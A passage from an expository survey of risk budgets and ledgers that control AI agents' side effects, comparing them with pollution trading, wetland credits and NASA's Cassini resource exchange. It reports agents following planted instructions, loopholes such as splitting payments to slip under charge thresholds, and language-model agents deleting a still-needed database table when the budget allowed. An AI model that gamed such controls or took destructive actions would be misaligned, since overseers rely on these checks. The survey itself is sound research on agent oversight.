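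When an owner pools several categories, multiplying every charge by the same factor leaves the exchange rates unchanged and is equivalent to shrinking the budget. Raising only the charges the owner doubts pushes the agent towards the categories the owner feels sure about. In the migration example, doubling the charge for a message from 5 to 10 units would make the agent stop sending messages and use its whole budget on files and purchases. That is an improvement only if the owner's confidence about files and purchases is justified.

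Charges that are accurate under normal conditions can also be too low when many failures happen at once. In one version of the simulation, the price alert lowered the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Each order then lost an average of 75% of its value, but the ledger charged only 52%. In 59% of runs, the fleet overdrew while the ledger showed it within budget. Raising the charges as soon as the alert began solved this. When the increase came 5 steps late, 39% of runs still overdrew, and when it came 10 steps late, the results were no better than with the charges unchanged.

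To test whether agents act together, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. An agent's choice of outside action depended much more on the task than on the agent. When many agents met the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. This is good evidence that a shared trigger produces shared behaviour, although the benchmark that supplied the planted instructions exists to test such attacks. The analysis does not show that recoveries fall at the same time, which caused the overdraws in 59% of runs.

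A single migration agent faces a similar problem across its categories. If the plan rests on a wrong assumption about the new provider, the agent may have to edit more files, spend more money and send more messages, and each of these may do more harm than usual. An owner who made the pool small, assuming that the categories rarely go wrong together, would be least protected in this case.

### What a percentile leaves out

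A charge based on the 95th percentile does not account for any disaster with a probability below 5%. Suppose a command has a 4% chance of destroying data worth 100,000 dollars and otherwise does no harm. The 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so the agent can run it any number of times without using any budget. Fifty such commands have an expected loss of 200,000 dollars and an 87% chance of causing at least one disaster.

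The problem also arises without rare disasters. An order that always loses half its value has a charge of 50%. The simulated orders have a charge of 52% but lose only 25% on average. An agent that switches from the simulated orders to ones that always lose half their value roughly doubles the expected loss, while the ledger total hardly changes.

*Expected shortfall*, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, is a better basis for charges when disasters are rare. It would put the charge for the risky command at 80,000 dollars. Mohammadi notes that expected shortfall has better mathematical properties than a percentile and would work with the design, but used percentiles because they take little compute to simulate and are familiar to operators.

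The simulation also based the ledger's charges on the true distribution of losses, which an owner would have to estimate. It left out refunds and did not test separate accounts for losses that money cannot measure. Because every charge was in dollars, the results show what happens when an owner misjudges losses measured in a single unit, but not whether anyone can convert a leaked file or an hour of downtime into dollars.

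### Charging against a safe default

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) handles more varied actions by first sorting them into seven classes. Each class has a *safe default*, a milder action that the software takes instead when the charge does not fit the budget.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | View an order | The action itself |
| Adding data | Append to a log | The action itself |
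| Small payment | Store credit below a threshold | The action itself |
| Changing data | Edit an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Refund above the threshold | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

If an action fits more than one class, outside commitments take priority. Chen puts them first because the owner cannot unilaterally withdraw from an obligation to someone else, whereas a monetary loss at least has a price.

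The charge measures how much riskier the action is than its safe default. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines it as

$$c^+(a) = \max\{0,\; \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0})\}.$$

Here $L_a$ is the uncertain loss if the agent takes action $a$, $L_{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default, and $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into one number. Chen's standard choice is

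$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta L}\big],$$

which gives large losses extra weight, and more of it as $\eta$ rises. Suppose a message to a supplier has a 10% chance of costing 50 points, and a saved draft costs nothing. With $\eta = 0.05$, the charge is 15 points, three times the average loss. If leaving the message as a draft would delay the migration at a certain cost of 4 points, the charge falls to 11. A rare disaster always has a positive charge under this formula, unlike under the percentile.

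The contract fixes the safe defaults in advance, so nobody can later choose a comparison that makes an action look safer. An action that lowers risk has a charge of zero and adds nothing to the budget, so it cannot offset other charges. The ledger subtracts a cautious upper estimate of each charge and returns nothing if the actual loss is smaller.

If the upper estimate for action $s$ has at most probability $\alpha_s$ of being too low, and these probabilities sum to at most $\alpha$, then total losses stay within total charges throughout the run with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For 95% confidence over 20 actions, each estimate could have a failure rate of 0.25%. The proof does not assume that losses are independent, but it does require each estimate to be right given everything that has happened so far. Estimates made from calm days do not meet that condition during an alert, so the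 guarantee does not solve Mohammadi's problem with shared triggers.

The three classes that are their own safe defaults carry no charge. To keep this exemption small, the contract sets a monetary threshold for small payments that does not rise with the remaining budget. Otherwise, an agent with plenty of budget left could make large payments without a charge. Chen records reading in a separate budget for privacy review, so an agent cannot offset more changes to data by reading less. The design leaves open how much to charge for a loss of privacy.

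Agents can trade freely among the four charged classes within one *underwriting boundary*, the set of actions that share a budget. Chen's theory allows the owner to draw boundaries by type of action and currency, which would produce separate caps. In the experiments, a boundary covered a whole scenario or run, so the budget was pooled.

### What the same contract released in four environments

Chen applied the contract to database maintenance, a simulated refund desk, and recorded runs from the retail and airline tasks of a public benchmark. Chen mainly measured the share of *authority* released, which is the weighted share of the agent's charged actions that the software allowed.

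| Environment | Sample | Average charge for all proposed actions | Budget that releases half the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database maintenance | 360 runs | 9,602 | 6,457 |
| Airline | 30 runs | 1,032 | 1,014 |
| Retail | 30 runs | 400 | 576 |
| Refund desk | 5 scenarios | 520 | 289 |

The budget needed to release half the authority varies by a factor of 22 across environments. Chen attributes the order of the environments to how irreversible the heaviest actions are in each. A budget of 1,000 units allows everything at the refund desk but no charged action in database maintenance, so an owner cannot reuse a budget that worked for one job in another.

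The refund-desk simulation offers the best comparison with ordinary controls. With no control, the average loss was 302 dollars. A fixed limit on each action reduced it to 287 dollars and released 75% of the authority, while a running budget of 700 units reduced it to 147 dollars and released 77%. The comparison favours a running budget but rests on five invented scenarios. The simulation also counts a wrongly refused refund as a loss, to avoid rewarding a system that blocks everything. This penalty seems too small, because the lowest reported loss, 13 dollars, came with a budget that released only a fifth of the authority.

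In the database runs, a small increase in the budget greatly increased losses. At 6,250 units, no run destroyed a table and the average loss was 227 dollars. At 6,500 units, 53% of runs destroyed one and the average loss was 947 dollars, close to the 1,075 dollars lost without controls. The charge for deleting a table is about 6,400 units, so only the larger budget could cover it. In the airline records, raising the budget from 500 to 750 units multiplied the estimated loss by 14, because the larger budget could cover bookings.

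Chen also tested three language models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on a live database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to remove outdated rows. With a budget of 500 units, the contract was certain to prevent every loss in all 30 runs, because the charges for the harmful actions were more than ten times the budget. With 6,500 units, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek deleted it in two. After a refusal, the models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further charged proposals. The actual harm depends on what the agent tries as well as on what the budget allows.

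The charges in this experiment set a questionable exchange rate. Deleting the table caused a $1,350 loss and used about 6,400 units, while removing the wrong rows caused a $700 loss and used about 5,750 units. The first loss was almost twice the second, but its charge was only 11% higher. If one unit stands for one dollar, each charge exceeds the loss by about 5,050, as it would if the estimator had added the same safety margin to each action.

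Adding the same margin to every estimate gives severe and mild actions similar charges, and it charges one large action less than two small ones. Two row removals would together lose 1,400 dollars and use 11,500 units, while deleting one table would lose nearly as much and use 6,400. An owner can avoid this effect by multiplying every estimate by the same factor instead, which would keep the charge for deleting a table close to twice the charge for a row removal.

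### The stress tests

Chen's stress tests check whether presenting the same economic effect in a different form lowers its charge. The original contract had two gaps. Several small payments could each fall below the threshold and incur no charge, although a single payment of the same total would have exceeded the budget. The software could also undercharge an action if it classified the action by the tool used rather than by its effect.

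Chen closed the second gap by having fixed rules identify the effect before the ledger prices it. For payments, the revised contract bases the charge on the running total $E$ that a customer has received within a period:

$$\Phi(E) = 1.5 \max(0,\, E - 50).$$

The charge for a payment of $\Delta E$ is then $\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$. The intermediate terms cancel when these charges are added, so the total charge depends only on how much the customer received. For example, the total charge for 500 dollars is 675 units, whether the customer receives it in one payment or ten.

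This alone would not have stopped the payments, since the test budget was 500 units. Seven payments of 50 dollars use 450 units, so only the eighth would exceed the budget. The revised contract therefore calculates the charge for the whole group before the first payment is sent. That works only if the software can identify the group in advance, which is harder when an agent decides on each payment as it goes.

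The same formula could help with deviations in general. In Chen's theory, $E$ can hold several quantities, so the charge can be higher when an agent both opens private files and sends outside messages. Someone would still have to work out the function, and the experiments did not test one with several quantities.

With the added clauses, the contract passed all the tests. Chen wrote the tests for this contract as small cases, with the ledger held in memory and a fixed time span. Chen presents the results as a list of conditions that a contract must meet, not as proof of security.

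### Several kinds of harm in one score

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, put exposure of personal data, contact with outsiders, irreversible changes and payments into a single budget. Their main purpose is to defend agents against attacks, but the cost formula is a pool of unlike harms. The rule-based part of the charge for one tool call is

$$c = b \times \phi_{\text{op}} \times \phi_{\text{ext}} \times \phi_{\text{pii}} + \phi_{\text{name}}.$$

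The base $b$ is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on a risk level that the software determines mainly from words in the tool's name and arguments. The factor $\phi_{\text{op}}$ is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for irreversible operations. The factor $\phi_{\text{ext}}$ is 1.8 for an outside target and 1 otherwise, and personal data raises $\phi_{\text{pii}}$ from 1 to as much as 2.5. The last term adds up to 2 units for names that suggest payments, passwords and similar risks.

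With a budget of 20 for the whole run, typical calls without personal data would cost:

| Call | Calculation | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk read | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Medium-risk write | 2 × 1.3 | 2.6 |
| High-risk message inside the company | 6 × 1.8 | 10.8 |
| High-risk deletion | 6 × 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Critical-risk message to an outsider | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 | 38.9 |

One deletion uses as much of the budget as 33 reads or about five writes, and the message to an outsider alone exceeds the budget. A language model then gives the call a second risk score. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they combine the two scores, so an owner cannot calculate the final exchange rates from the paper.

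Multiplying the factors makes the charge for a call that combines risks larger than the sum of the charges for each risk alone. Charges for separate calls are only added together, so the formula adds nothing extra when an agent reads personal data in one call and contacts an outsider in the next, although the language model is shown the earlier calls and may raise its score.

Before each step, the software samples 200 possible outputs and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of their scores. The step can go ahead if that average is within the remaining budget. Afterwards, the ledger subtracts only the score of the output the agent actually produced. Suppose a step scores 15 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. An agent with 20 units could take six such steps in a row if each scored 1, whereas Chen's ledger would subtract an upper estimate of 15 for the first, leaving too little for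 a second. The more generous rule would be reasonable if a low score meant that no harm occurred, but the score is only another estimate of risk.

In experiments with GPT-4o as the agent, the budget lowered the success rate of direct attacks from 73% to 40%. The experiments do not compare one shared budget with separate budgets for privacy, money and irreversible changes. The method errs toward caution. On one benchmark, again with GPT-4o, it flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky and missed 4% of the risky ones.

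### Who sets the exchange rates

None of the four designs lets the agent set its own charges, but they give the job to different people and programs.

| Design | Who or what sets the charges | What a charge measures | Trades the agent can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Developers, with checks by the agency that buys the system | Irreversibility | Any mix of tool calls with the same total |
| Mohammadi | Tool specifications and a trusted pricing service | Likely loss after recovery | Any mix within a single budget, none between separate accounts |
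| Chen | A contract and a calibrated estimator | Extra risk compared with the safe default | Any mix of the four charged classes within a boundary |
| Pan and colleagues | Fixed rules and a language model | A general risk score | Any mix of steps in the run, including reads |

In Sahoo's design, the commander chooses the size of the budget but not the scores, and the same split can occur in the other designs. An owner can consider a limit of 20 units modest without realizing that it allows a deletion in exchange for 33 reads. Showing the owner a few such swaps in natural units when they approve the budget would make the exchange rates easier to judge.

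The experiments also do not show how agents respond to charges. Mohammadi's purchasing agents follow fixed probabilities, and most of Chen's results come from replaying proposals that language models made without a budget. In Chen's live tests, the models could react to a refusal, but the tasks did not offer a category with a lower charge that would do the same job. Both designs allow separate accounts that would stop a migration agent from giving up file changes to send more messages, but neither Mohammadi nor Chen has tested them.

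## What existing trading schemes show

Governments and space agencies have let companies and research teams trade limited allowances for decades. These schemes show what participants do when they can swap one burden for another, a choice that experiments with agent budgets have not yet given agents. In some schemes trading lowered costs without raising any total, but in others it moved harm to places where it did more damage.

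### A fixed total and tradable permits

Under *cap-and-trade*, a government limits how much of a pollutant a group of plants may release in a year and issues permits that add up to that limit. Each plant must hold a permit for every unit it releases, and plants may buy and sell permits. A plant that can reduce its pollution cheaply therefore makes extra cuts and sells its spare permits to plants where cuts cost more.

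In *Regulatory Trading* (2023), law professor David Weisbach gives an example of two plants, Low and High, named for their costs of reducing carbon dioxide. Each emits 100 units, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 to 100. To add invented prices, suppose that Low's first unit of reduction costs 1 dollar, its second 2 dollars and so on, while each unit costs High three times as much.

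If both plants have to cut 50 units, Low pays 1,275 dollars and High pays 3,825, for a total of 5,100. But High's fiftieth unit costs 150 dollars, and Low could cut a fifty-first for 51. Both gain if Low makes that cut and sells High the permit for, say, 100 dollars. They keep trading until Low has cut 75 units and High has cut 25, when the last unit costs each of them 75 dollars. The cuts now cost 2,850 + 975 = 3,825 dollars, a quarter less than before, and the plants still emit 100 units in total.

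The government could have ordered this split itself only if it had known both plants' costs. An owner has a similar reason to pool an agent's deviations, because the agent learns during the job which category needs more of the budget.

The best-studied trading scheme covers sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-burning power stations that causes acid rain. In 1990 the US Congress capped annual emissions, mostly from power stations, and let the plants trade permits nationwide. Emissions fell to about half their 1980 level, and Weisbach reports that they fell faster and at lower cost than expected. *Apples for Oranges* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2001) reports that in 1995 the utilities emitted 40% less sulphur dioxide than their permits allowed, and that economists estimated compliance cost up to 40% less than it would have under the existing rules.

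The savings are less certain than the emission cuts, because plants measured their emissions with accurate monitors, but nobody could measure what they would have spent under different rules. The cap caused most of the cuts, and trading made staying under it cheaper.

### When the same total does more harm

A total in tons can stay the same while the damage grows. Weisbach uses the term *hot spot* for when the harm from one more unit depends on who emits it. Carbon dioxide doesn't create hot spots, because it mixes evenly through the atmosphere. Hot and poor countries suffer more from warming, but a ton emitted in Ohio harms them as much as a ton emitted in China. Suppose instead that Low and High release a poison that is safe up to 50 units in any one neighbourhood. With equal cuts, both neighbourhoods are safe. After the trade, High's neighbours are exposed to 75 units, although the total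 is still 100.

When the sulphur market was being designed, analysts warned that some Midwestern plants would keep emitting and that their pollution would fall as concentrated acid rain in the East. Congress allowed national trading anyway, and the later reviews that Weisbach cites did not find the expected hot spots. The plants that had caused the most concern were old, which made them the cheapest to replace with cleaner technology. This was lucky, because the rules did nothing to ensure that the cheapest cuts would prevent the most harm.

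*The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), by Chan, Chupp and colleagues, estimates that trading saved power plants a little over 200 million dollars in 2002. It also estimates that damage to health was more than two billion dollars higher than if each plant had emitted only what its own permits covered. Permits had moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the East, where more people lived downwind. The study is evidence against trading one ton for one ton across the whole country, but not against having a cap, which still removed millions of tons of pollution.

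The trades in Los Angeles were more lopsided. Under a local regulation called Rule 1610, oil refineries and other large polluters could avoid reducing their own emissions by buying and scrapping old cars. Both refineries and cars emit volatile organic compounds, which help form smog. Companies scrapped more than 17,000 cars. Environmental justice groups objected that four refineries, close together and near two Latino communities, accounted for most of the trades. The groups said the cars had spread their fumes over 12,000 square miles while the refineries released theirs over only 20, which makes each ton from the refineries 600 times as concentrated.

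Salzman and Ruhl report these figures as the critics' claims. The figures describe where the emissions went and do not measure illness. Weisbach also warns against blaming trading for a hot spot that any practical alternative would have produced. That defence is weak here, because without the trades the refineries would have had to cut their own emissions or install new equipment.

### Units that differ in place, type or time

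Salzman and Ruhl argue that trading protects the environment only if the units are fungible in the ways that matter for the goal. Units can differ in place, type or time, and under Rule 1610 they differed in all three, but the ledger recorded only tons. The rule covered more than 600 compounds, some of which cause cancer, and critics said that the refineries' mix was more carcinogenic than the cars'. Timing mattered because these compounds form smog only in sunlight and together with nitrogen oxides, so an extra ton adds nothing to the smog when nitrogen oxides are scarce. Car emissions follow a regular daily pattern, while refinery emissions have their own peaks.

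Wetlands are even harder to exchange. A US developer who gets permission to fill a marsh may have to replace it with wetland elsewhere. The developer can often do this by buying credits from a *mitigation bank*, which restores wetlands. *No Net Loss* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2005) gives the example of a developer who fills 25 hectares and has to restore 50.

The country gains wetland area but can still lose flood protection, because the old marsh may have protected a town while the new one has hardly anyone living near it. If the developer destroys a mature wooded swamp and the bank plants seedlings, wildlife loses habitat until the trees grow. The restoration may also fail. Before banks became common, developers usually restored wetlands themselves, and a Florida agency found that only 27% of such projects succeeded. A review in the San Francisco Bay Area found that 2 of 58 projects had succeeded.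 At Florida's rate, 50 restored hectares would yield 13.5 successful ones, about half of what the developer filled in.

Mitigation banks were supposed to do better than that, but Weisbach knew of no recent study of whether they have. He is sceptical because neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to care about quality. A developer who buys a wetland credit needs only the regulator's approval, and can ignore the wetland afterwards. An agent in a pool that refunds repairs has much the same incentive, because it recovers its allowance when the ledger accepts the repair, whether or not the repair lasts.

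Markets in habitat for endangered species have similar problems. An isolated site may replace land that was part of a large connected area. The two sites may also support different populations of a species, and biologists may not know which population the species needs more.

An official exchange rate creates another difficulty. Salzman and Ruhl imagine a scheme in which one acre of habitat A counts for five acres of habitat B. If an acre of A is worth 100,000 dollars to a builder and an acre of B costs 5,000, the builder can clear an acre of A by paying 25,000 dollars for five acres of B, and will want to do so with every available acre of A. Salzman and Ruhl warn that traders will exploit such gaps between the official rate and outside prices, as they do with national currencies. The migration agent that spent its whole budget on 20 messages exploited the same kind of gap.

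A pooled deviation budget measures everything in a *universal currency*. Regulators could do the same, using money or risk to health, but Salzman and Ruhl found that trading schemes rarely do. A measure of health risk doesn't fit losses such as habitat, which have little to do with human health. Careful risk assessments also take months and produce a range of estimates, while a trade needs a single number at once. The software that runs an agent's ledger avoids the delay by using charges fixed in advance, but those charges still hide the range and may still measure the wrong thing. A more detailed currency, such as a score for each service that a wetland provides, would hide less. Regulators have tried such scores, but they usually choose simple measures like acres because everyone understands them and they cost less to use.

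### Carbon dioxide equivalents and the choice of horizon

Most pollution markets don't let companies trade one substance for another. Greenhouse gases are the main exception. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, put six of them into one unit by comparing each with carbon dioxide. The conversion uses a gas's *global warming potential*:

$$\mathrm{GWP}(H) = \frac{\int_0^H F_{\text{gas}}(t)\, dt}{\int_0^H F_{\mathrm{CO_2}}(t)\, dt}.$$

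Here $F(t)$ is the heating caused at time $t$ by what remains of one ton released at time 0, and $H$ is the *time horizon*, the number of years over which the heating counts. Methane heats the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but most of it breaks down within a few decades. Part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so methane's exchange rate falls as the horizon gets longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave these figures for methane from fossil fuels in its 2021 assessment:

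| Time horizon | Tons of carbon dioxide equal to one ton of methane |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 82.5 |
| 100 years | 29.8 |
| 500 years | 10.0 |

Suppose a gas company leaks one more ton of methane and makes up for it by cutting 29.8 tons of carbon dioxide. The net effect of this trade depends on the time horizon, which people have to choose because physics determines only the heating in each year. Over the usual 100 years, the trade is neutral. Over 20 years, it adds the equivalent of 52.7 tons of carbon dioxide, and over 500 years it cuts the equivalent of 19.8 tons.

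The unit also hides differences in how much scientists know about each gas. The IPCC's uncertainty about each of these figures is more than 30% in either direction. Salzman and Ruhl add that scientists knew much less about the sources of methane than about those of hydrofluorocarbons, another gas in the Kyoto group, although a ton of carbon dioxide equivalent looks equally certain for both. Even warming is only a proxy for the damage it causes, which is what people care about.

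An owner who sets charges for an agent also has to choose a time horizon, and often does so without noticing. Suppose an outage does 10 points of harm a day for three days, and a leaked customer list does 1 point of harm a day indefinitely. Over ten days the outage does 30 points of harm and the leak does 10, so the outage's charge should be three times the leak's. Over a hundred days the leak does 100 points of harm, so the outage's charge should be less than a third of the leak's. If the owner counts only the harm done before the migration ends, the charge for leaks will be far too low compared with the charge for outages.

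### Where regulators can use trading

Weisbach lists five conditions under which trading works well, with carbon dioxide as his model case. The harm must not depend on the source, and regulators must be able to measure what the parties trade. The cost of reduction must vary widely between parties, there must be enough buyers and sellers for an active market, and people must not have strong moral objections to the trade itself.

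A trading scheme requires more measurement than an ordinary rule does. To enforce a rule that every chimney needs a filter, an inspector only has to look for the filter, but if plants may trade emissions, someone has to measure the emissions. In markets for water quality, farms can earn credits through practices such as planting cover crops, but regulators have to estimate how much pollution this prevents because they can't easily measure what runs off a field. A 2013 survey found about three dozen such programmes, many with few trades. Forest offsets, which pay landowners to store carbon in trees, have led to plausible accusations that sellers received far too many credits.

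US fuel-economy credits also depend on an estimate. A manufacturer can use credits from its cars to cover a shortfall in its light trucks, at a rate based on assumed lifetime mileages of 195,264 for a car and 225,000 for a truck. The estimate makes trading possible, but the credits don't measure how much fuel any vehicle actually saves.

Trading is rare outside environmental law, and Weisbach offers four reasons. The stakes are often lower, so they don't justify the cost of running a market. Hot spots, where harm is concentrated in one place, may be more common. If factories could trade safety obligations, for example, the workers at a factory that paid to do less would bear all the extra danger. Sometimes trading conflicts with the purpose of the rule, as when the rule exists because people lack the good information that trading requires. In other cases, Weisbach thinks, regulators have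 never tried it. He considers trading plausible in some of the six areas he examines, which include workplace safety, bank regulation and the minimum wage.

By these conditions, an agent's deviations seem poorly suited to pooling. The agent can often save a lot by choosing the mix of deviations, which favours pooling. But the harm depends heavily on whether a unit of budget goes on a file change or a message, there is no market, and some owners would object to any trade that involved private data. How well the ledger can measure deviations also varies. It can count messages exactly, but pooling requires a measure of how much harm they do.

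### The Cassini resource exchange

NASA tried something closer to an agent's budget when it built Cassini, a spacecraft launched to Saturn in 1997. Separate teams built the scientific instruments, and each team had limited amounts of mass, electrical power, data rate and money. Robin Hanson, who ran the Cassini market as a graduate student, wrote in an email that managers usually hold back perhaps 10% of each resource and give it at the last minute to the teams that seem most desperate, which gives everyone a bad incentive (Hanson 1999). *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson 2010) adds that teams learn to hide whatever they haven't used, in case a manager takes it.

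Cassini's managers instead gave the teams the whole reserve, about 15%, at the start and let them trade with each other. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) describes a chain in which team A gives mass to team B, B gives money to team C, and C gives power to A. A broker and a computer program helped find such combinations. Money for each year was a separate resource, so a team with more than it needed in one year could lend the surplus and earn interest. The project's three senior managers could veto trades. NASA promised to fly every instrument that arrived on time and within its limits.

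The cost of Cassini's instruments rose by less than 1% over the initial estimates, according to Wessen and Porter, and their total mass fell 7% below what the teams had first proposed. Matson reports that all 18 instruments on Cassini and its Huygens probe flew. By comparison, *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* found that 26 sets of instruments for NASA science missions cost an average of about 74% more than their initial allocation. NASA also used barter for Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, and its instruments arrived on time.

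However, NASA has tried barter on only these two missions, and most of the accounts come from people who helped to design or run the exchange. Wessen and Porter's account of Terra relies on a telephone conversation with a manager. *Optimization of space system development resources* reports that average costs fell by 3.4% across 300 simulated projects, but the simulation's builder checked it against Cassini, so it is not independent evidence.

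It is also unclear how much trading helped. The Cassini teams knew that the managers had no reserve left to rescue them, and that their instruments would fly if they kept within their limits. This might have controlled costs even without trading. Different trading rules also led to different results when Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994), in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, tested possible market designs in economic experiments.

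### Exchange between holders and conversion in a pool

Cassini's trades could not change the total of any resource. The managers had already given out all the mass, so a team could gain a kilogram only if another team gave one up. The small rise in cost must therefore have come from outside the exchange, and the fall in mass from lighter designs.

This is *exchange*, in which holders swap amounts that already exist. Write $x_{ki}$ for the amount of resource $i$ that team $k$ holds, and $\Delta$ for the change that a trade makes. Every exchange satisfies

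$$\sum_k \Delta x_{ki} = 0 \quad \text{for every resource } i.$$

A pooled budget allows *conversion*, in which one holder gives up an amount of one category and gets a new amount of another. If the agent keeps its total charge the same, the only requirement is

$$\sum_i w_i \, \Delta d_i = 0.$$

An exchange of mass, power, data rate and money has to balance each of the four separately, whereas a conversion has to balance only a single account, so it can change the total in each category.

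Suppose two migration agents each have separate caps of 50 file changes and 4 messages. If the first gives the second 20 of its file changes in return for 4 messages, it makes the same swap that the single migration agent made within its pool, but with another agent.

| | File changes | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, before the exchange | 50 + 50 = 100 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Two agents, after the exchange | 30 + 70 = 100 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
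| One agent, before the conversion | 50 | 4 |
| One agent, after the conversion | 30 | 8 |

The owner of the two agents doesn't need to know how harmful a message is compared with a file change, because outside parties will receive at most 8 messages whatever rate the agents agree on. With the pooled agent, the number of messages doubles, and the owner has to rely on the weight of 5 units being right. An owner with a fleet of agents could therefore get some of a pool's flexibility by capping each category across the fleet and letting the agents trade their shares.

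Exchange is safe only if it doesn't matter who holds the allowance. Sending all 8 messages to one supplier may do more harm than sending 4 to each of two. The sulphur market had this weakness because it fixed the national total of sulphur dioxide but in effect converted emissions in the West into emissions in the East, one for one. A scheme can thus be an exchange in one set of categories and a conversion in a finer set.

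The savings in the sulphur market and the results on Cassini are therefore better evidence for letting agents swap shares of fixed totals than for pooling. Wetland credits and greenhouse gas conversions are closer to pooling, and both depend on exchange rates that are hard to defend.

### One spender and no market price

On Cassini, a team gave up mass only if it preferred what it got in return, so each trade needed the agreement of two teams that knew their own instruments. Managers could also veto trades. In a pool, a single migration agent has nobody to trade with and decides both what to give up and what to take. The owner bears the harm but has no part in the decision, much like the people who lived near the Los Angeles refineries.

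A pool also has no equivalent of a permit price that responds to demand. If many power plants want to emit more, the permit price rises until some choose to cut their emissions instead, and the total stays under the cap. In the original migration pool, the twentieth message has the same charge as the first. A designer who wants the charge to rise has to base it on an estimate of the harm, because there are no other buyers to push it up.

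Even a real market would not supply that estimate of harm. The price of a sulphur permit reflects what it costs a plant to remove another ton, not what that ton does to people's lungs. Congress dealt with the harm separately when it set the cap. If an owner auctioned message allowances among several agents, the price would likewise reflect how useful messages were for their tasks. The overseer of a pool has to estimate the harm another way.

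Trial and error is one way to set prices, but it suits some categories much better than others. *The Costs of Creating Environmental Markets* points out that markets arrive at prices through repeated mistakes and corrections, and that those mistakes can do great harm when people trade things they can't repair or replace. An owner who undercharges for file changes can restore the files and raise the charge before the next run, but by the time they discover they have undercharged for messages, suppliers have already read them.

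## Rules that forbid or restrict trades

An owner who can't learn the right charge for a category without first suffering the harm can restrict trades instead. The rules range from taking a category out of the pool to allowing any transfer that someone approves. Stricter rules depend less on accurate charges but block more plans that the owner would have welcomed.

### Features the agent may change only with permission

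An owner can exclude some kinds of deviation from trading. Zhang, Durfee and Singh give a precise version of this rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their agent may change *free* features of its environment, such as its own position, but must leave *locked* ones alone. It treats *unknown* features, which the user hasn't mentioned, as locked until the user gives permission to change them.

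Write $x(s,a)$ for the number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less, and $r(s,a)$ for the reward. The agent solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{changed}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The agent may never enter these states, so no amount of reward can justify a change to a locked feature. A further constraint keeps $x$ consistent with how the world moves between states.

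Suppose the owner of the migration agent locks messages to outside parties and withdraws the 20 units set aside for them. The agent has 80 units left for file changes and overspend, which do 1 point of harm per unit, so it can do at most 80 points of harm. But it can't warn a customer about an outage, even if the warning would prevent far more harm than it causes.

The agent may also find that no permitted plan finishes the job. Zhang and colleagues think asking about every unknown feature would be too tedious for the user, so their agent first works out which answers could change its plan. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The slower routes all require opening an inner door, and two of them also require moving a box. The robot never asks about another box and another door because they aren't on any route it would choose.

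If the user will answer only one query about a few features, the agent chooses the query by *minimax regret*. The regret of query $q$ is the most the agent could lose by asking it instead of some other query $q'$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,F} \big[\, u(q',F) - u(q,F) \,\big].$$

$F$ is the set of features the user would let the agent change, and $u(q,F)$ is the value of the agent's best permitted plan after it gets the answer to $q$. The agent asks the query with the lowest regret.

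For example, suppose the migration agent has a permitted plan worth 10. If it could restart a shared database, it could follow a plan worth 30, and if it could contact a supplier, it could follow one worth 18. The agent may ask about only one of these actions. If it asks about the supplier, the worst case is that the owner would have allowed the restart but not the contact, and the agent loses 30 − 10 = 20. If it asks about the database, the worst case is the reverse, and it loses 18 − 10 = 8, so it asks about the database.

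Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each, and it always found the query with the lowest regret. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The calculation can become very slow, because the work doubles with each relevant feature in the worst case. Shortcuts may lead to a less useful query, but they don't make the robot less safe, because it still changes only what it has permission to change.

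### Ranked objectives with limited slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that an agent under this kind of rule stops work if side effects are unavoidable. They want it to finish the task and do as little damage as possible along the way. Their agent puts the task first and side effects second, and the owner sets a *slack* $\delta$, the most task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects:

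$$\min_\pi \; N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta.$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected task reward of policy $\pi$, $V^*$ is the highest possible, and $N(\pi)$ is the expected penalty for side effects. The slack is measured in the task's own unit, so the owner doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay a dirty rug is worth. However, if $N$ covers several kinds of side effect, it is a pool too and still needs exchange rates between them.

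Suppose the fastest migration takes 10 days and 8 unplanned messages, a slower one takes 11 days and 4 messages, and the slowest takes 13 days and no messages. The agent sends 8 messages with no slack, 4 with one day of slack, and none with three days.

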